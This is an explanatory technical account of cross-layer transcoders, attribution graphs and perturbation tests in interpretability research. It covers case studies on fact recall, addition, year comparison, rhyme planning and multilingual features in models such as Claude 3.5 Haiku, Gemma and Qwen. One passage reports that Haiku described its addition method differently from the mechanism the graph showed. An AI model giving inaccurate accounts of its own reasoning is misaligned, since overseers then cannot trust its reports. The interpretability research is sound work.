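A CLT approximates only a model's MLPs. Its targets are the MLP outputs y^ℓ, so none of its features represent what attention heads compute, and each feature's decoders write only to the token position where that feature is active. When researchers replace the MLPs with a CLT, they keep the model's original attention blocks, normalization, token embeddings and output matrix.

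The results of attention enter the CLT because x^ℓ includes everything that attention has written up to that point. A feature for France can be active at the word "is" because a head copied information there from "France". The CLT represents what the MLPs do with that information, but it does not explain why the head attended to "France".

For some behaviors, the part missing from the trace is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the first "Aunt". When they traced this prediction in Haiku, they found direct links from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. The trace did not show that the model had selected "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

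## Replacement models and attribution graphs (March 2025)

A trained CLT predicts MLP outputs but doesn't by itself explain how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the model's MLPs with the CLT to test how much of the model's behavior the CLT's features could reproduce. They then built a separate version of this replacement model for each prompt they studied, in which the direct effect of any feature on any later feature is a single number.

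### Replacing every MLP

The replacement model runs like the original, except that the CLT replaces the MLPs. At each layer, the CLT's encoder computes feature activations from the residual stream at the MLP's input. The sum of what these features and those from all earlier layers write to this layer then replaces the MLP's output. The attention blocks run as usual on the resulting residual stream.

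Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model's predictions with those of 18L, the small research model, on short passages from an open text dataset. They kept only prompts on which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's top token matched 18L's on 50% of these prompts. Smaller CLTs matched less often, as did per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features.

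The 80% limit removes easy predictions, on which the match rate would probably be higher. On the remaining prompts, a modest error can change the top token, for example if 18L gives one word a probability of 45% and another 40%. The 50% therefore doesn't estimate the match rate on ordinary text or the share of the computation that the CLT captures. Still, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, and in those cases it can't explain the original model's answer.

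### A replacement model for one prompt

The local replacement model removes this discrepancy for a single prompt. It also uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, but takes its attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, it adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. In the two-layer example from the previous section, the true output of layer 2 was (0.5, 3.2) and the prediction was (0.5, 3), so the correction is (0, 0.2).

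With these corrections, every internal state and every output probability equals the original model's. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT is accurate. An untrained CLT with random weights would match just as exactly, because the corrections would make up for its errors. Better tests are how much of the computation runs through features instead of corrections, and whether the local replacement model still behaves like the original when something changes. Its behavior can diverge because the corrections stay fixed when a researcher alters a feature, while the CLT's real error would change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

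Freezing attention and normalization makes the effects between features linear. In the original model, changing one feature can alter both where an attention head attends and what it copies. With the attention weights fixed, the change affects only what the head copies, and this effect is linear.

Normalization divides a vector by its length, which depends on every entry. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). If a feature adds (3, 0), the vector becomes (6, 4), which has length 7.2 and normalizes to (0.83, 0.55). The second entry falls from 0.8 to 0.55 even though the feature added nothing to it. If the denominator is frozen at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), so the feature's effect is (0.6, 0), which is proportional to what it added.

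Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that the feature applies to that input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that, for a given input, transcoders and the copying done by attention heads form a strictly linear graph. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features and the error corrections. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the trace includes what the attention heads moved but not why they moved it.

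### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. It has a node for each active feature at each token position and a node for each token's embedding. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, with enough of them to reach a total probability of 95%, up to ten. In the cases that Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three were enough. An error node at each layer and position represents the correction added there.

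Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one ends there without an explanation. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input. Scrambled text is unlike most of the training data, so the CLT probably predicts the MLP outputs for it badly.

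The edges follow from the linearity of the local replacement model. Take a source feature s at layer ℓ_s and a target feature t at a later layer ℓ_t, at the same token or a later one. Let d_s^ℓ be the decoder vector through which s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t the encoder vector of t. Before the threshold, the target's input is e_t · x^(ℓ_t), where x^(ℓ_t) is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written. Let J_(ℓ→ℓ_t) be the matrix that carries a vector written at layer ℓ, at the source's position, to x^(ℓ_t) at the target's position. The source writes a_s d_s^ℓ to each layer before the target's, so its total contribution is

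A_(s→t) = a_s Σ_(ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t) e_t · (J_(ℓ→ℓ_t) d_s^ℓ)

This is the weight of the edge from s to t. J is the Jacobian of the original model with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant. It is a sum over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. At each layer, the vector can stay where it is, which multiplies it by the identity matrix, or pass through a head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and its copying matrix W_OV. If the source and target are at the same token and the only head between them gives that token a weight of 0.3, then J = I + 0.3 W_OV. If they are at different tokens, only the head can connect them, so the identity term drops out.

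The formula extends a_i × (d_i · e_j), which Dunefsky and colleagues derived for per-layer transcoders, to features with several decoders and to all possible routes. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start at the output and compute inputs only for the nodes that influence it most. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, released by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), builds such graphs for several open models, with at most 7,500 feature nodes by default.

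### A worked example

In the two-layer example, the layer-1 feature has activation 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the layer-2 feature has activation 1 and decoder vector (0.5, 0). Suppose a target feature at layer 3 has encoder vector (1, 0.5) and the token's embedding is (0.4, 0.2). Suppose also that the CLT predicts layer 1 exactly and that there is no attention or normalization, so J is the identity.

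| Source | What it writes | Edge to the layer-3 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 feature | (2, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 3) at layer 2 | 2 × (1 + 0.75) = 3.5 |
| Layer-2 feature | (0.5, 0) at layer 2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Layer-2 error node | (0, 0.2) at layer 2 | 0.1 |
| Token embedding | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 4.6, which matches the target's input when calculated directly. The residual stream contains (0.4, 0.2) + (2, 0) + (0.5, 3.2) = (2.9, 3.4), and the dot product of this sum with (1, 0.5) is 4.6. The target is active if 4.6 exceeds its threshold.

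One line in *Circuit Tracing* omits the source activations from this sum, which would make the two features' contributions 1.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 instead of 4. The edge weights defined in the same paper do include the activations, and these weights add up to the target's input.

The edge of 3.5 is the sum of 2 from the layer-1 decoder and 1.5 from the layer-2 decoder. The 1.5 replaces part of what the model's second MLP does, but the graph shows a single arrow from layer 1 to layer 3. That arrow also combines routes through different attention heads.

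### Connections that hold on every prompt

An edge depends on the prompt through the activation and the attention patterns. For two features at the same token, the part that travels only along the residual stream is the activation multiplied by a fixed number:

V_st = e_t · Σ_(ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t) d_s^ℓ

Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight. In the example, the virtual weights are 1.75 and 0.5. A complete table of them would show the replacement model's connections for all prompts, except the connections that run through attention.

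In practice, interference weights make such a table hard to read, as they do for per-layer transcoders. For a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, the largest virtual weights included connections to features for agriculture and oil refinement. The researchers also sampled 1,000 features and checked whether connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in that sample.

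One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task, such as two-digit addition. Another is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features occur together. For a source i and a target j, Ameisen and colleagues use

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is the average over tokens and the abbreviation stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the target's activations on four tokens are 1, 3, 0 and 0. A source with activations 2, 2, 0 and 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 gets a TWERA of 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1. A source that is active only on the third token gets 0, even if its virtual weight is 10. Ranked this way, the strongest inputs to the game feature were mostly sensible, including features for board games, card games and the word "play".

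The correction has its own faults. Some connections with tiny virtual weights get a large TWERA just because both features are common. Also, if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is 0 however strong the suppression is.

Attribution graphs include only active features. If a model gives an answer because something kept a feature inactive, the graph omits that feature. Researchers can add it by hand if they suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

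### Measuring influence and pruning the graph

With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most matter little, but an edge's importance can't be judged from its size, because a strong edge may lead to a feature that has no effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure each node's influence on the output along all paths.

They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of these shares. If Â is the matrix of shares, the influence over paths of every length is

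B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output node receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature receives 70% from embeddings and 30% from another error node. The feature's influence on the output is 0.8. The embeddings have an influence of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the two error nodes have a combined influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Pruning first keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges, which together account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, and *circuit-tracer* uses the same defaults. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and keeps about one edge in 500.

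The results below show the effect of the node threshold for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph attributes to features and embeddings. Here, pruned nodes count as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

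The procedure ignores signs, so it ranks a feature as highly influential even if the feature raises a token's score by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another, for a net effect of zero. Pruning can keep such a feature and drop one with weaker effects that don't cancel.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers simplify it by grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts contributed to writing a D, so the researchers treated them as one. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. Their published diagrams show selected parts of the pruned graphs. They did not measure how much of the behavior these parts account for, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting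 features, such as those that detect a math problem.

### Two scores for a graph

The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that comes from embeddings along paths that pass only through features. In the example above, it is 0.56. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output node has a fraction of 0.8 and, by definition, a weight of 1. The feature has a fraction of 0.7 and a weight of 0.8. The completeness score is therefore (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 0.76.

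The replacement score is lower because it doesn't count a path that has an error anywhere on it. If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from the previous node and the rest from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the path is. The replacement score is 0.8 for a path with one edge, 0.64 for two edges and 0.41 for four.

Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of the same prompts made with a CLT and with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. The figures below come from individual graphs and are not averages. The path lengths are for a prompt with an analogy between capital cities, and the scores are for a sentence about contacting a patent examiner.

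| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from embeddings to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The CLT and the PLTs have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length alone could explain this. Raising each completeness score to the power of the graph's path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs, close to the actual replacement scores. This check is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests that the two graphs lose about as much to errors at each step, and that the CLT's graph scores higher because it has fewer steps. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the original model actually performs the steps that the CLT's graph omits.

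Ameisen and colleagues also plotted averages over a set of 260 prompts, without giving the numbers. Changing from PLTs to a CLT produced the biggest improvement. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns.

Zhuo and colleagues give exact averages for four CLTs of equal size on Qwen3-8B, over 100 prompts. These don't include PLTs.

| CLT | L0, summed over layers | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
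|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

All four keep about 90% completeness even though they leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. This may be partly because the scores use absolute values. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −2 to a target and the error node contributes 1, the features' net contribution equals the error node's, but the features are credited with 5/6 of the input. Contributions from error nodes with opposite signs are also added this way, so using absolute values favors features only if their contributions cancel more than the errors' do.

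The JumpReLU CLT has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Comparing graph scores therefore requires knowing L0, as does comparing FVUs.

### Amplification chains

Paths are shorter in the CLT graph largely because it collapses chains of many similar features that activate one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, a few Copenhagen features at layer 1 replace the whole chain.

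A model has a reason to build such chains because the residual stream grows with depth, so the model must keep strengthening any information it still needs. Ameisen and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Turner, who found that this growth is exponential in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that the growth makes room for new information, because a layer can write the new information at a larger size and let normalization shrink everything older, instead of erasing the old information by writing its negative.

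Merging the chain makes the graph easier to read and helps prevent gaps in the trace. If the PLT for layer 5 has no Copenhagen feature, what layer 5 adds to the signal comes from an error node, and the researcher can't trace it back to the word "Copenhagen". A CLT feature at layer 1 can write directly to layer 5, so the researcher can trace the connection without finding a separate feature for each layer.

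In the PLT graph, but not the CLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. If the model really works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents it, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a case of mechanistic unfaithfulness. The PLT graph alone can't establish that the model does, because its features are approximations too. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) later showed in a toy model with a known mechanism that a CLT can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps.

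### How to change a cross-layer feature

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing a feature and observing what the model does. With a cross-layer feature, the obvious method is to add its decoder vectors at each layer while the model runs, but this counts effects twice. Suppose layer 1 writes a property with strength 1, the second MLP reads it and adds another 1, and a CLT feature at layer 1 represents both contributions. Adding the feature's decoder vectors adds 1 at each layer. The real second MLP also responds to the change at layer 1 and adds another 1, so the total change is 3 instead of 2.

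Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP output in that range should be after the change, and fix the outputs at those values. MLPs in later layers compute their outputs as usual. They keep attention patterns fixed at their values from the original prompt, because the graph is based on those same patterns.

The range has no natural end point. A short range leaves out some of what the feature writes, and a long one prevents the MLPs inside it from reacting. In most of their case studies, the researchers tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to the negative of their original activation, or to a larger negative multiple, because setting them to zero hardly changed the output. Both choices make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, but harder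 to tell whether the graph predicted the effect's size correctly.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a researcher sets the layer-1 feature in the worked example to zero and patches layers 1 and 2. This removes (2, 0) from the first MLP's output and (0, 3) from the second's. The input to the layer-3 feature falls by exactly 3.5, as the graph predicts. But the drop would match the prediction for any decoder vectors, even random ones, because the researcher subtracts the same vectors that the edge formula multiplies by the target's encoder. The result therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the model's second MLP, because the patch fixes that MLP's output.

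Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with frozen attention, experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, and completely certain if the patch extends to the layer where the target reads. The later effects are more informative. If feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A automatically weakens B, but whether C and the word also weaken depends on the original model's MLPs.

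Ending the patch earlier also makes the test more informative. If the researcher changes only layer 1, the real second MLP computes its output from the changed input. If that MLP was amplifying what layer 1 wrote, its contribution of (0, 3) shrinks or disappears along with layer 1's. If it was working in parallel from the original token, the (0, 3) remains and the target's input falls by only 2.

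### Results of the perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a feature's influence score predicts its effect on the output. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions. Influence over all paths predicted this effect best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. The graph's indirect paths therefore contain real information about the model, which supports using influence for pruning.

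They also compared pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They removed each feature by patching its own layer and the next two, and recorded the relative change in every later feature. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and these changes was 0.72. Few pairs showed strong influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. Some of this agreement must come from direct edges to targets within the patched range, which pass the test automatically. Computing the correlation only for targets beyond that range would be a stricter test. The comparison also ignored signs, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes activation from suppression.

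The most demanding test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model and compared how their internal states changed. The disturbances included random directions, feature encoder vectors and changes to earlier features. One layer after the disturbance, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The smallest possible error at a cosine similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the local replacement model's response at that layer is about the right size, and most of the error is in its direction.

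The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could become drastically wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible. In the original model, a growing disturbance increases the normalization denominator, which limits the disturbance's effect, while in the local replacement model the denominator stays fixed. Larger CLTs also did slightly worse on direction despite their lower reconstruction error and better interpretability scores, so improving these usual measures did not make the CLT respond more like the original model.

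PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest PLTs errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up less in the CLT because its paths are shorter. On this test, neither the CLT's much simpler graphs nor the PLTs' longer ones were clearly more faithful to 18L.

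## What cross-layer transcoders showed about computation across depth (2025–2026)

Most findings from CLTs explain how one model completed one prompt. Many come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with the 30-million-feature CLT. The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These cases show that a mechanism can occur in a model, but not how common it is.

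Some of these findings are supported only by a graph, and others by interventions in the original model. Even the interventions use directions from the CLT, so fully independent support has to come from methods that don't use a transcoder.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that runs alongside these two steps.

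The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model answer with words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". Similar substitutions worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

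The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect "Sacramento". It is weaker evidence of where in the model that step ends. A cross-layer California feature has decoder vectors for many later layers, so it might write part of "Sacramento" itself. The test is therefore cleanest if the patch stops before the layers that choose the capital.

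The finding also holds for a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations, report replications on open models. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activated Texas features and then features that promote "Austin", while other paths ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The first release of *circuit-tracer*, which supported this model, used per-layer transcoders, so the intermediate step doesn't seem to depend on the cross-layer design. A CLT tends to merge successive steps, so it is unlikely to have created a false Texas step in Haiku, but it could exaggerate the direct path.

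### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". To see what each feature responds to, they recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a plot of these activations, a feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one for particular final digits appears as a grid of points.

Two paths through the graph handle different properties of the answer:

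| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Both numbers | "something near 36 plus something near 60" | "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" |
| Sum | "near 92" | "ends in 5" |

Features late in the model combine two properties of the answer, that it ends in 5 and that it is close to 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Almost no features represent the full answer before the last layers. The researchers call the features in the middle row lookup table features because each one stores an entry of an addition table.

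The researchers suppressed features by setting them to the negative of their original activation, which mostly affected one path at a time. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 on the first number weakened the "6 + 9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5, while the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened that path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 didn't fit the pattern, because the model answered 91 although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

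Some of the changes inside the graph follow automatically from how the patches work, but the answer 98 does not, because the model's later layers had to produce it. The model's behavior therefore supports the separation of the two paths, as does the CLT.

The "6 + 9" lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of 38 to 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active just before the publication year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count from 1959. Replacing it in the citation with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the result on the original sum, because the researchers had identified the feature on one task and correctly predicted its effect on another.

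When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described a different method, which was to add the final digits, carry the one and add the tens. But the graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

### Why one step cannot produce a general sum

The lookup features may seem a roundabout way to add, but Ameisen and colleagues argue that some such intermediate step is unavoidable. By the equals sign, attention has copied information about both numbers to the same position. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the input to a feature that reads this information has the form p(x) + q(y), where p depends only on the first number and q only on the second. For any such functions,

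[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature is then active on a pair that adds up to 4 or 6, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" for all pairs of numbers directly from the two numbers.

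A "6 + 9" feature satisfies this constraint. It can receive 1 when the first number ends in 6 and 1 when the second ends in 9, with a threshold of 1.5, so it activates only when both are true. A later feature can combine several of these lookup features to represent any sum ending in 5.

The argument applies to CLT features and ordinary ReLU neurons, but not to the gated neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which multiply two such inputs. If one input is x + y − 4.5 and the other is 5.5 − (x + y), a gated neuron with a ReLU gate gives a positive output for whole numbers only when x + y = 5. A CLT for a model with gated neurons could therefore need an intermediate step that the model does not.

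### A helix or a lookup table

A study published shortly before the CLT results describes addition very differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without transcoders. They fitted the residual stream at a number a with

h ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a learned matrix. The first entry grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers, so on the circle for T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. A line combined with a circle traces a helix.

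A model can add numbers by rotating along these circles. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

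To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on sums with the first number changed, replaced the state at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real state and 6.13 for the same number of directions chosen for their variance. But the helix isn't a complete description of how models represent numbers, since the directions chosen for variance did better on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

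The contrast with the lookup features led Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues to warn that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure. The training objective rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometric arrangement. Two coordinates can describe a position on a circle of ten digits, but both are nonzero for most digits, so a sparsity penalty favors ten features that are each active for one digit. These features still distinguish all the digits, but their activations no longer show that 6 lies next to 7 on a circle. A researcher could recover that only by comparing the features' decoder vectors.

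Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary. A model may represent numbers on a helix while its neurons, which can only apply simple thresholds, each handle part of the rotation. Some important CLT features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with periodic functions, but others, such as a feature for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described this way. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artifacts of the number representation. The two groups studied different models, so neither result directly tests the other.

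The helix study independently supports the broad division between size and last digit. Nikankin and colleagues also found support for it in neurons that respond to the numbers or to the result at different levels of precision. The evidence for the lookup features comes only from the CLT and interventions on its features. This evidence shows that these directions affect the answer, but not that the model divides the task the same way the CLT does.

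Another objection is that a graph for 36 + 59 records one calculation, not a general method for x + y. Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed this by examining the virtual weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the same circuit, though one that still describes only the CLT's weights. It runs from features for single numbers through lookup features to features for sums.

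### Comparing years in GPT-2

The "greater-than" task gives a better test of whether a CLT breaks a general operation into pieces, because Hanna and colleagues had already identified relevant neurons in GPT-2 small. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model. They built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest direct effects on the ten most likely next tokens. They then varied the starting year and calculated which final years each feature promoted.

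Many of the features were relevant to the task. The feature with the strongest effect on the ending "18" was in layer 8 and tended to be active just before later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But it promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so after 1790 it would still promote 62. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. It promoted endings from about 10 to 30 and suppressed larger ones, even though those are valid too.

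The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found behave more like a comparison. Each tends to suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, over a wide range of starting years. The CLT features approximate the same operation by combining general preferences for large numbers with rules for narrow ranges. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow rules to how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. They also describe a feature that promotes even endings after odd starting years, which has no obvious use in this task.

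The independent neuron study confirms that the CLT found the right kind of computation, but it found that the computation takes a different form. Goodfire selected features using only the year 1711, so similar features probably exist for other ranges. A single graph would have led a researcher to describe the rule too narrowly, but combining many graphs might recover the general rule, as combining many sums did for addition.

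### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Planning is harder to establish than arithmetic, because a model that produces a suitable word may have chosen it at the last moment. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, rhyme features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the graph for "rabbit" to show features for rhyme and meaning combining just before that word.

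Replacing these features at the line break with one for "green" changed the last word of the second line. The same change at other positions had no effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The injections also changed the earlier words in the line. One line that had described a "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When the researchers suppressed only the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that led to "habit".

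The original model generated these lines, several words after the position of the intervention, so the evidence does not depend on the CLT's graph being right. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the CLT may have missed these features, or Haiku may not have planned.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to look for the same behavior in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

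A simple case is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for the expected noun were already active at "is". Removing them made the models less likely to choose "an", and multiplying their activations by five corrected many failures. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held later features fixed, which suggests that the noun features act largely through later features that promote the article.

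In couplets, however, Qwen 3 planned forward but showed little backward planning. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed its rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those for another rhyme, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then tested whether the words leading up to the rhyme had changed to suit it. The model was no more likely to complete the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original one. A few circuits in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

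Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, which would fit the trend across the Qwen models. The Qwen tests don't contradict the Haiku result, because they used different transcoders and a stricter, automatic measure of backward planning. They do show that a rhyme feature active early in a line is not enough evidence that a model is composing the line around it.

### Shared and language-specific features

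Lindsey and colleagues compared how Haiku completes the same prompt, "The opposite of 'small' is", in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs share features for smallness, opposites and largeness, and separate features for the language of the text help select the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

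The researchers could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt gave a suitable synonym in all three languages, although this took six times the features' normal activation. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. However, the graphs omit an important link, because the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the graphs keep attention patterns frozen.

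The researchers compared the features active on translations of the same paragraphs to see how far this sharing extends. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was greater in Haiku than in their smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. However, the shared features promoted English words more directly than words in other languages.

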